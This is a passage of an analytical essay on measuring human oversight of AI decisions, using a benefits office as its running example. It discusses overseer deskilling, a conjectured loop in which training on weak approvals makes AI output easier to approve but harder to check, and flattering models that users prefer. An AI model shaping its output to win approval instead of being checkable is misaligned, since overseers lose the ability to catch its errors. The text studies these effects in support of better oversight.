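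The tennis data also show that appeals can leave most mistakes uncorrected. Players are on the court, have a strong interest in the result and can challenge within seconds, yet their challenges corrected only 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls within 100 mm of the line. A claimant who has to understand a refusal letter and wait months for a ruling is in a much weaker position.

Baseball provides evidence on how long people remember a correction. In 2026 Major League Baseball let players challenge umpires' ball and strike calls, with an automated system giving the final ruling. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,447 challenges, of which 54% succeeded. When the system ruled that an umpire's strike zone was too narrow at one edge, the umpire called a wider zone at that edge for the rest of the game. Umpires also shifted towards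 a narrower zone after the system ruled that theirs was too wide, but that shift may have been due to chance.

Neither shift was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, although small ones could have persisted. The umpires had also not become better at separating balls from strikes near the corrected edge. In the coding-agent experiment, alertness after a visible failure was also short-lived. So if a reviewer at the benefits office opens more payslips on the afternoon after a reversed refusal, that is only weak evidence of learning. The office should look again a week later and check whether the reviewer is catching more errors as well as opening more documents.

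### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

All of these loops could run in the wrong direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the damage may then spread to the AI system. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Good oversight requires critical judgement, knowledge of the field and awareness of what the system is doing.
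2. People who work with automation for a long time get less practice in all of these.
3. Their oversight gets worse, and they approve the system's output more readily.
4. Developers use people's approvals and ratings to train and evaluate AI systems.
5. Approvals from weak overseers therefore reward output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans.
6. Such output gives people less to examine, so their oversight gets worse still.

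The claim that skills can decline has the best evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres who had been using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it. But the study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so differences in the patients or the season may explain part of the fall. The review's search found no other direct evidence of this kind.

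*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people who judged whether news items were real. They did about 21% better while discussing the items with an AI, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. Waning interest could have contributed to the decline.

Early reliance may also make later errors harder to notice. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers or both. In a later article on his research, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola reports that formats built for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. He also reports that this reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. The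 article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The people in these studies used AI to do a task, and most were not responsible for checking it. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that assistance can weaken skill than that oversight does. The coding-agent experiment is evidence against the second claim, since participants caught more silent defects after seeing the results of their first tasks. Oversight may improve through practice with quick feedback and decay over long periods without it. The fall in blocked commands during Anthropic's test sessions doesn't show whether oversight weakens skill, because tiredness or boredom could have caused it, and testers might recover from either overnight.

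The steps about training are mostly conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". Developers are known to train language models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, so approval could plausibly reward the wrong qualities. But they present no experiment in which developers trained a system on approvals from tired or deskilled reviewers and found that its output had become harder to check. They mention that developers are moving towards feedback from AI models. If so, a weak human reviewer's approvals would influence training less than the argument requires.

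Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing the conjecture by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows more signs of fatigue. A correlation would not establish that training caused the change, because tired users may also give the agent different tasks. A benefits office with a system that learns from approvals could run a more direct test by retraining one copy on all reviewers' decisions and another only on decisions that assessors had checked. It would then show reviewers flags and explanations from both copies at random, with the same planted errors in each. If reviewers had a lower d′ with the copy trained on all decisions, the office would have evidence that weak oversight had made the system harder to oversee.

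## Aspects of reasoning that resist quantification

The indicators in the earlier sections count or score things such as overrides, caught errors, opened documents or switched answers. There are four reasons to think that such numbers will always leave out part of a reviewer's reasoning. Some aspects go unmeasured only because an office lacks suitable test cases, but for others no amount of data would produce a meaningful number.

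### Two reviewers with identical logs

The simplest argument concerns two people who do the same things for different reasons:

1. An office's software records which documents reviewers open, how long they take, what they decide and what they write.
2. Two reviewers can leave the same record even though only one of them considered whether the flag was right.
3. Engagement is that consideration.
4. The record therefore cannot settle whether a reviewer was engaged, however detailed it is.

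Suppose payslips with arrears run to two pages and all others fit on one. Nadia overrides a flag because she has read the words "arrears, one-off". Tom overrides it because he has noticed that flags with two-page payslips tend to be wrong. He counts the pages, waits a minute and clicks. His shortcut works, but he hasn't considered the claimant's income.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes the same problem in an image classifier. The classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. On pictures that fit this pattern, a classifier that recognised the animals would have given the same answers.

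One could object that altered cases would distinguish the two. The classifier mislabels a husky in the snow, and Tom would be fooled by a two-page payslip whose second page contains only a pension notice. Planted errors and clean cases are such altered cases.

Testing reviewers with altered files can reveal only whether they rely on the details that were changed. A reviewer who passes may still be relying on an untested detail, such as the employer's name or the month. A file with 20 yes-or-no features has over a million possible combinations, and an office can test only a few hundred. This limit matters less than the numbers suggest, because people probably rely on a few convenient shortcuts, and the office can test the likeliest ones first. But the office can't learn from these tests whether a reviewer read the payslip in a particular case.

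### Expertise without words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi is the usual source for the idea that skill is partly **tacit**, meaning that people have it without being able to state it. Applied to reviewers, the argument is:

1. Skilled people know things that they cannot put into words.
2. They use this knowledge while attending to something else, and lose hold of it when they focus on the details.
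3. Experts can therefore recognise what is wrong with a case quickly, without comparing options or being able to say how they knew.
4. An office that looks for long reviews and full explanations will mistake such experts for people who aren't thinking.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that he could ride a bicycle but could not say how he kept his balance. He explained this by distinguishing what we attend to from the details we rely on to do so. When we focus wholly on one detail, he wrote, "we destroy its meaning". Something similar happens when people repeat a word aloud until they hear only sounds.

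The psychologist Gary Klein's study of firefighters supports the third premise. He found that experienced commanders recognised a fire as a familiar type and knew the usual response, rather than comparing options as he had expected. They might imagine how that response would play out, and look for another only if they foresaw a problem. Klein called this **recognition-primed decision-making**. The benefits expert who spots a double-counted allowance in four seconds may work the same way.

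Careless judgements, like intuitive ones, are fast and wordless, and may feel just as certain to the person making them. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), started from opposing views of intuition but agreed that judging its likely quality requires asking how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback has to be immediate and accurate.

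Benefits claims are fairly predictable, since arrears mean much the same on every payslip. But reviewers who only confirm flags seldom learn which ones were wrong, so their intuitions may deserve little trust. An office can test these quick judgements directly by measuring reviewers' hits and false alarms under a time limit.

A defender of the argument can reply that a good score shows only that the expert can tell right flags from wrong ones. The office still won't know what she bases her judgements on, so it can't predict how she will do when the payslips change or teach her successor the skill. We can therefore measure how accurate tacit judgement is, but it is much harder to recover its content. Her score may also decline over time, since Mitchell and colleagues list "intuition rust" among the reported effects of sustained AI use.

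### Weighing hardship against fraud

Suppose the rules allow a reviewer to waive an overpayment if repaying it would cause hardship. A claimant owes £900 because she didn't report a second job. She is behind on her rent, and her explanation is only half convincing.

1. Some decisions depend on how much weight a reviewer gives to competing values, such as sparing a family hardship and deterring fraud.
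2. To score such a decision, an office needs either a correct answer or a scale on which it can compare the values.
3. There is no answer key, and hardship and fraud risk have no common unit.
4. Agreement among reviewers cannot replace the answer key, because they may share a bias.
5. No score can therefore show how well a reviewer weighed the values.

The fourth premise is easy to underestimate. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One developer gave the same instructions to two AI agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. That confidence is misplaced if both agents learned the same mistake. Benefits reviewers who all trained in the fraud unit may likewise agree that a missing form signals dishonesty.

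Values also affect what people check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Some concentrated on fairness in borderline cases, some looked for points the AI had awarded unjustly, and some chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. If one reviewer from each group checked 30 answers, a log would show the same count for all three. Choosing by enjoyment is hard to defend, but deciding whether to spend more time on borderline cases or on undeserved points is a value judgment.

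In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) raises the best objection, that people can compare things without a unit of measurement. Justice has no unit, such as a "Justone", yet a policy of rejecting immigrants because of their names is plainly less just than one of fair quotas. An office could therefore test reviewers on clear cases. For example, a reviewer who pursues a homeless family for £40 but waives £9,000 for a landlord with ample savings has weighed the reasons badly.

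Such cases catch only gross failures. Kozlovski mainly argues that reasons often make several options acceptable without showing that one is best or that they are equally good. Suppose experienced assessors cannot choose between waiving the £900 and recovering it in instalments. If the options had equal value, any small improvement to one, such as a clearer letter about the instalments, would make it the better choice. But the assessors would probably still be undecided. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it suggests that the two options are not equal on a single scale. Some reply that the assessors' idea of "better" is merely vague and that a more precise definition would settle the matter. The office would still have to choose that definition, and its choice would depend on its values.

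Ruth Chang, whose work Kozlovski discusses, holds that a person in this position can rationally commit to one option and so gain a new reason to prefer it. On her view, two reviewers could decide the £900 case in opposite ways without either making a mistake. An office could still check whether each had considered both the rent arrears and the doubtful explanation.

### Responding to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account for debates about autonomous weapons, which many people wanted to keep under "meaningful human control". Their **tracking condition** requires a decision-making system, including its human operators, to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, restate it as a test: a system tracks a reason if, and only if, changing that reason would change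 what the system does. The condition describes whole systems, but the underlying theory of responsibility is about people, so it extends naturally to a reviewer:

1. A reviewer who reasons about a claim responds to reasons, so the decision would have been different if the evidence had pointed the other way.
2. This responsiveness is a disposition, which concerns situations that didn't arise as well as the one that did.
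3. A single decision shows what the reviewer did in one situation.
4. A single decision therefore cannot show that the reviewer was responding to reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrate it with a tennis fan. The fan leaves a Wimbledon final to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off, certain that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. Federer later won the real match too. The fan's belief was true and reasonable, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

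A reviewer can be engaged without their judgment tracking the facts. If somebody has misfiled another claimant's payslip, and it happens to show the same income as the right one, the reviewer may study it carefully and correctly confirm the refusal. But they would also have confirmed it if the refusal had been wrong, because they were relying on someone else's payslip.

One objection to this argument is that people measure dispositions all the time. Engineers break a sample of bolts to learn how much weight the rest will bear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves want a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, and accept that people may need to set a reasonable threshold. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports an attempt to assess meaningful human control in partly automated driving by combining behavioural measures,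 questionnaires and qualitative data.

Bolts from the same batch are nearly identical, but a reviewer may differ a great deal between Monday morning and Friday afternoon. If a reviewer catches 60% of planted back-payment errors, that measures their tendency to catch that kind of error under those conditions. A claimant before a tribunal wants to know whether anyone responded to the evidence in her own claim, and the 60% gives her only a rough starting estimate.

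A single rate also mixes up different failures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a person with agoraphobia who sees that someone in the street needs help but can't bring himself to go outside. A reviewer may likewise recognise that a flag is wrong but confirm it because her manager dislikes overrides. Reasons also differ in how close they are to the action. Baum and colleagues explain that a self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly but still not follow its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A reviewer may read every payslip correctly but lose sight of the office's duty to help people claim what they are owed, which would become visible only over many claims.

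### What an office could measure, interpret or neither

The four arguments therefore don't all lead to the same conclusion. In the table, "not yet measured" means an office could get a number if it had enough suitable cases.

| Aspect of reasoning | Status | How an office could learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reviewer uses the evidence or a shortcut | Not yet measured | Vary one feature of a claim at a time |
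| Whether an expert's quick judgements are accurate | Not yet measured | Count hits and false alarms under a time limit |
| Whether decisions respond to reasons in general | Not yet measured | Sample many claims under different conditions |
| What an expert goes by | Trained interpretation | Interview the expert about particular claims |
| Whether a reviewer considered another explanation for this flag | Trained interpretation | Have the reviewer think aloud, or replay the session |
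| Whether a reviewer considered both hardship and fraud | Trained interpretation | Compare the reviewer's account with the file |
| How well a reviewer balanced them when reasons leave both options open | No meaningful scale | Only clear failures are detectable |

It is harder to say whether an office can measure how well reviewers notice that the question itself is wrong. Suppose a case is flagged for a reviewer to check whether a couple's joint income exceeds the limit. The reviewer finds that the sum is correct, but that the two adults are lodgers who share a kitchen, so the office should not have added their incomes. An office that has thought of this mistake can plant it in a case and count the reviewers who notice.

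The most valuable discoveries, though, are of mistakes nobody has thought of, so an assessor has to read the reviewer's objection and judge whether it is sound. If the reviewer objects that the benefit shouldn't depend on joint income, the dispute is about values and a score can't settle it. The same kind of insight can therefore fall into any of the three classes.

Software teams face a similar difficulty. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that their oversight was moving from inspecting finished code towards judging whether the code suits the system's architecture and context and will be maintainable. A test can confirm that a program does what someone requested, but it usually takes a person to judge whether they requested the right thing.

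Knowing when to stop is another borderline case. If a claimant's regular wage alone exceeds the limit, nothing in the bank statement can bring her income below it, and a competent reviewer may leave the statement unopened. The office can measure whether the statement would have changed the decision, but only the reviewer can say whether they skipped it because they realized it couldn't matter or because they were bored.

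### Think-aloud sessions, interviews and replays

In a **think-aloud protocol**, people say what they are thinking as they work. Ericsson and Simon set out the theory behind the method in *Protocol Analysis* (1984), arguing that people can voice a thought they are already attending to without changing it, but that explaining the thought requires extra thinking. The researcher therefore says little more than "keep talking". Unreliable introspection is less of a problem here because the reviewer voices thoughts as they occur instead of working out afterwards what caused a decision. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, whereas giving explanations tended to improve it.

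Thinking aloud reveals the order of a reviewer's thoughts and the ideas they rejected. A reviewer who says "That's high for March. Second job? No, it's arrears" has considered and ruled out a second job, which a log would not show. The method reveals little about an expert who decides in four seconds, who may have nothing to say until they reach the answer.

For experts, Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) described the **critical decision method**. An interviewer would use it in the benefits office roughly as follows:

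1. The expert chooses a difficult claim from memory and tells the story of it.
2. The two of them build a timeline and mark the points at which the expert's view of the claim changed.
3. For each point, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they expected next and what else they might have done.
4. The interviewer asks what would have happened if a detail had been different, and what a novice would have missed.

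In the last step, the interviewer and the expert discuss altered versions of the case. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method with nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could often sense that a baby had an infection before tests confirmed it. The interviews identified the signs the nurses relied on, including some that the medical literature of the time did not list. Experts may therefore be able to explain some knowledge that seems tacit if they are asked better questions. But they remember unusual cases best, and knowing how a case ended can affect what they remember noticing.

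In a **replayed-session interview**, the researcher plays back a recording of the reviewer's screen and pauses it to ask what the reviewer was thinking. This doesn't interrupt the original work, and it links thoughts to logged events, so the researcher may learn whether a two-minute pause was a calculation or a phone call. However, reviewers may infer a plausible thought from the recording instead of remembering what they thought. Holding the interview the same day, before revealing whether the decision was right, should reduce that risk.

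### What observers of software engineers found

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents. The developers brought their own tasks, thought aloud for about 40 minutes, then drew diagrams of how they supervise. They distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. In both cases the agent runs and the developer may type nothing, so a log of inputs could look the same. One developer read the agent's reasoning for signs of error, another used the time to plan the next task, and a third sometimes watched YouTube. A fourth said he would read for a bit, do something else, and stop the agent if something seemed "really off".

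Much of the supervision also happened before the agent started. Developers wrote goals, limits and criteria for success into a plan, and some revised it repeatedly with the agent. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues kept lists of things the agent must never delete, while others left the default settings unchanged. Two people who never interrupt their agents may therefore have done very different amounts of work to make interruptions unnecessary.

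People who review every line of code can still differ in how well they understand it. One of those developers read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another had reviewed every line of a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit". They are a real example of the two reviewers in the first argument, and we know how they differed because an interviewer asked.

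Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four engineers at one company using an agent to write a script for combining spreadsheets. All four were attentive during planning. While the agent wrote the code, two looked around the room, which their computers would not have recorded. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only half understood what the first function did.

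The title quotes the most experienced engineer's reaction to a screen of output. That remark alone would have made him look disengaged, but he was also the one who noticed inconsistencies in the result and gave the agent clearer instructions until it was right. Failing to recall the number of functions is also weak evidence of disengagement, since nobody needs that number to check a spreadsheet. Catalan and colleagues conclude that engagement declined as the task went on, but their study covered only four people and one task, and the decline may partly reflect how little the agent left them to do.

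The studies also disagree about how much developers watch agents at work. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said they rarely did, while those studied by Park and colleagues treated monitoring as a normal stage of supervision. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and concerned fairly small tasks, so practice may have changed since. People may also watch more than they say. Both studies have an obvious source of bias. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company as the researchers, and Park and colleagues showed developers an older model of supervision before they drew their own.

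### Agreement between coders

To turn transcripts into data, researchers write a codebook that defines categories, such as "considered another explanation for the flag", and then sort passages into them. If the categories are clear, two people who code the same transcripts separately should mostly agree. They would also agree sometimes by luck, so researchers often report **Cohen's kappa**, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

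κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 transcripts and each decides that the reviewer considered another explanation in 50 of them. If they had labelled transcripts at random in those proportions, both would say yes 25% of the time and both would say no 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 80 transcripts, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6, which means they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. With 100 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76.

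Two coders can agree on 80% of transcripts and still do slightly worse than chance. If each says yes to only 10% of transcripts, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of −0.11. In the coding-agent experiment, two researchers agreed on 75% of the checks they both coded. That would be a kappa of 0.5 if there were two equally common categories and 0.69 if there were five.

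Kappa is meaningful only if the coders work separately and calculate it before they discuss their differences. Dhanorkar and colleagues instead used discussion to improve their categories. One researcher saw the developers' habits, such as trusting code that passes its tests, as risky shortcuts, while another saw them as ways of coping. After going back to the interviews, the researchers agreed to describe the habits as imperfect but necessary shortcuts. A kappa calculated after that discussion would be close to 1, but it would not show whether someone outside the team would interpret the interviews in the same way.

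### Interpretation as measurement

A measurement theorist might reject the contrast between measuring and interpreting. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and he counted sorting into categories as its simplest form. On this view, a trained coder who applies a stated rule with a known error rate is measuring, just as a thermometer with a known error is.

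Under some assumptions, the coders' agreement even reveals their error. Suppose each coder classifies a transcript correctly with probability *q*, whether or not the reviewer considered another explanation, and the two coders' mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

For 80% agreement, each coder's chance of being right, *q*, is about 0.89. A majority vote of three such coders would be right about 96% of the time. The office could also correct its totals. If one coder finds that 60% of reviewers considered another explanation, the true share is about (0.60 − 0.11) / (0.89 − 0.11), or 63%.

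The assumption that coders err independently is the weak point, because they may all credit articulate reviewers with more thought than those reviewers gave. If one transcript in ten misled every coder, 80% agreement would mean that each coder was right only about 79% of the time, and a panel of three would be right about 86% of the time instead of 96%. To find such shared errors, an office could ask staff to record some sessions in which they really check a claim and others in which they only talk as if they were checking it, then test whether coders can tell them apart.

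The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that having a rule for assigning numbers to something doesn't show that it is quantitative. His objection applies to rating "depth of reasoning" from 1 to 5, because averaging the ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has shown. It doesn't apply to a yes-or-no judgement about whether a reviewer considered another explanation.

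The measurement theorist's case is therefore strong for most of what requires trained interpretation, but it doesn't extend to the £900 overpayment. Coders can reliably record whether a reviewer considered both the rent arrears and the doubtful explanation. But an error rate for how the reviewer weighed them would require a correct weighting, which doesn't exist when the reasons leave both options open.

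## When engagement is worth its cost

An office that could measure engagement perfectly would still have to decide how much it wants. At 13 minutes each, reading 1,000 ten-page files takes about 217 hours, which is more than a reviewer works in a month. Behavioural economists treat attention as a scarce resource that people allocate much like money. A reviewer who barely looks at a claim may therefore be making a reasonable choice, and a low engagement score is hard to interpret without a benchmark. **Warranted engagement** is the amount of scrutiny that a case's stakes and risk of error justify, given the time and attention that scrutiny takes.

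### The checking rule

Let *e* be the probability that a flag is wrong, *L* the loss if nobody catches the error, *h* the chance that a check catches it, and *K* the cost of the check. If the reviewer skips the check, the expected loss is *e* × *L*. If the reviewer checks, the expected loss is *K* + *e* × (1 − *h*) × *L*. Checking is the cheaper choice when:

*e* × *h* × *L* > *K*

Suppose a ten-minute check costs the office £4 in wages and catches 80% of errors, and a wrong refusal costs the claimant £900.

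| Type of claim | Share of flags wrong | Expected loss a check prevents | Is a £4 check warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steady wage | 0.4% | £2.88 | No |
| Ordinary flag | 5% | £36 | Yes |
| Payroll feed failed that day | 20% | £144 | Yes |
| Ordinary flag, only £40 at stake | 5% | £1.60 | No |
| Ordinary flag, payslip missing from the software | 5% | £0, because *h* is 0 | No |

A reviewer who skims the claims with steady wages and studies those from the day of the payroll failure would have a fairly low average review time, but would be spending effort where it does the most good. In the case in the last row, the office should repair the software before asking anyone to look more closely.

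In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) applied this arithmetic to short business briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. Looking up the source of one figure took 3 minutes, so a full check took 27. Each error that escaped meant a loss of 600 minutes. Full checks caught every planted error, so *h* was 1 and full checking saved time overall when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

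The reviewers in Lijo's experiment were AI models whose instructions stated these costs, so the results are not direct evidence about people. When the models had the true error rate, nearly all checked either every line or none. At an error rate of 2%, three in four checked none, and at 10% or higher, all checked every line.

In another test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. Models given this rate let no errors through. When Lijo told the models that the rate was 3%, 29 out of 40 looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Skipping the check would have been correct if the rate had really been 3%, because the expected loss would have been only 18 minutes per brief. Using the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. These models would look careless in an activity log, although they applied the rule sensibly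 to the rate they were given.

Most checks are a matter of degree, and Lijo also models how long to look. Suppose the time needed to find an error is random, with an average of *κ* minutes, and repairing it costs *R*. If the chance of finding it in the next minute stays constant, the best checking time is:

checking time = *κ* × ln(*e* / *e*₀), where *e*₀ = *κ* / (*L* − *R*)

The reviewer should not check at all when the error rate is below *e*₀. This threshold is about 0.85% if the search takes 5 minutes on average, a repair takes 10 minutes, and the loss is equivalent to 600 minutes.

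| Error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% |

An ideal reviewer of a system that is right 99% of the time would therefore miss most planted errors. The exact figures depend on the assumed pattern of search, but Lijo proves that, whatever the pattern, a reviewer who expects fewer errors should never check for longer. An office that set one target hit rate for every system would require too much checking of some systems or too little of others.

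### Inferring attention from choices

**Rational inattention** is a theory of what people would learn if they weighed the value of information against the effort of getting it. According to *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), it began with the economist Christopher Sims's model of costly information processing. The usual measure of information is the reduction in Shannon entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty. In the standard version, a person chooses what to learn so as to maximise:

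expected payoff − *λ* × information gained

Here *λ* is the cost of one unit of information to that person. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) credits Matějka and McKay with working out what optimal choices then look like. Suppose right and wrong flags are equally common, and a correct decision is worth *x* more to the reviewer than a wrong one. The formula becomes:

share of correct decisions = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*/*λ*))

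If a reviewer gets 80% right, *x*/*λ* must be about 1.39. Doubling the stakes should raise the share to 94%. But if only 5% of flags were wrong, the same reviewer at the original stakes should accept every flag unread, because doing so is right 95% of the time. The stakes would have to more than double before it was worth looking at any file. In this theory, someone who works hard on one mix of cases can do best by disengaging completely on another.

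Nobody can observe *λ* directly. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed how to test from choices alone whether some cost of attention could explain a person's behaviour. Two conditions must hold:

- The person could not do better by taking every case in which they chose one action and choosing another action instead.
- The person could not do better in total by moving their attention between situations, for example by giving low-stakes cases the scrutiny they gave high-stakes ones and vice versa.

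Suppose a reviewer earns *x* for each correct decision, and the office compares low and high stakes on the same mix of claims. If *A* is the share of correct decisions, the condition on moving attention is:

*x*(high) × *A*(high) + *x*(low) × *A*(low) ≥ *x*(high) × *A*(low) + *x*(low) × *A*(high)

This simplifies to [*x*(high) − *x*(low)] × [*A*(high) − *A*(low)] ≥ 0. In plain terms, accuracy must not fall when the stakes rise.

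The condition on switching actions can show how a reviewer weighs wrong refusals against wrong payments. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.64, who on average catches 25 wrong flags and overrides 47.5 correct ones, would do better by accepting every flag if the two mistakes were equally bad. The overrides make sense only if a wrong refusal is at least 1.9 times as bad as a wrong payment (47.5/25). The reviewer also accepts 902.5 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, which makes sense only if a wrong refusal is at most about 36 times as bad (902.5/25).

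A benefits office could plant equally difficult errors in £40 and £900 claims. If a reviewer was better at telling correct flags from incorrect ones in the £900 claims, they would seem to be looking more carefully when more money was at stake. Equal results could mean that the reviewer always looks carefully or never does. The method also detects only attention that affects decisions.

In theory, advice can increase people's effort as well as reduce it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* shows that AI advice can make decisions worse when it arrives before people gather their own information, because it changes what they then gather. For example, a reviewer who gets 97% of claims right without help might stop checking after seeing a flag that is right 95% of the time. But *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) describes a 2024 model in which machine predictions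 improve accuracy and can also lead people to make more effort.

### Making checks cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the cost-benefit view in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall.

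The first study had 340 participants and varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the AI's path had no detectable effect on overreliance in easy or medium mazes, but reduced it in the hardest ones, where tracing a route unaided took the most work.

The next two studies reused some of these results and varied how hard the explanation was to check. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the path was a written list ("left, up, right") than when it was a highlighted line. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong suggestions, though only 15 saw this version.

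In the fourth study, 114 participants did some mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They relied less on wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. In the fifth study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze without an explanation and earning fewer for one with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

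These results support the view that people respond to how much effort checking takes. They also show that good outcomes don't always require much effort. Someone who sees a blue line running through a wall can reject the answer with hardly any thought, so measured effort could fall just as overreliance disappeared. Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggest that cognitive forcing works by making it harder to simply accept an answer.

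The mazes were low-stakes, some participants enjoyed them, and the explanations always exposed the error. The benefits system's one-line explanations don't expose errors in this way, so a reviewer still needs the payslip to check the decision.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The usual evidence that accurate AI makes people stop trying is an older field experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. It had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 job applications and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The correct answers came from the applicants' scores in an international skills survey. Recruiters worked either without AI or with AI recommendations that were 75%, 85% or 100% accurate. They knew how accurate their AI was, and all recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

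Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the AI's recommendations less often than those with the 85% AI. They did significantly better on a ten-point score that combined correctness with confidence, but the groups did not differ significantly on correctness alone.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the approximate accuracy from Dell'Acqua's regression results:

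| AI support | Accuracy of recruiters' decisions | Accuracy of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Worse AI | 75.4% | 75% |
| Better AI | 74.4% | 85% |

Recruiters with the better AI did more harm than good when they overrode it, and would have gained more than ten percentage points by accepting all of its recommendations. Collins therefore objects to the lesson that they needed to pay more attention. Under the checking rule, their lower effort was at least in the right direction, because when the AI's error rate falls from 25% to 15%, the expected benefit of a check falls by 40%.

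Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, since its p-value was only just below 0.05. The instructions differed in wording as well as in the stated accuracy, describing the company as "very pleased" with one tool's candidates and "pleased" with the other's. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort, but they concern prediction software built for a 2020 study, so they are better evidence of a general tendency than of how recruiters use current AI.

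### Radiologists who misweigh advice

The checking rule assumes that people who make an effort use what they learn. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested this with professional radiologists, varying whether they saw AI predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently help. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) describes the radiologists as overconfident because they gave the predictions too little weight. It adds that Caplin and colleagues (2025) also found only modest gains from AI assistance because people overestimated their own accuracy.

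The radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Suppose a benefits reviewer starts out undecided, reads a payslip and judges the refusal 80% likely to be right (odds of 4 to 1). The system has reached the same figure from the same payslip. If the reviewer treats this as independent confirmation, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, without any new evidence.

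An engaged person can still underweight advice or double-count evidence. A low weight of advice could reflect careful disagreement or overconfidence. Before paying for more checking, an office should find out whether checking improves its reviewers' decisions.

### Paying people to think

Later work has tried to change the incentives. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a reviewer who can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own. If solving the case takes effort *K*, and a correct decision is worth *x* more to the reviewer than a wrong one, the reviewer should accept when:

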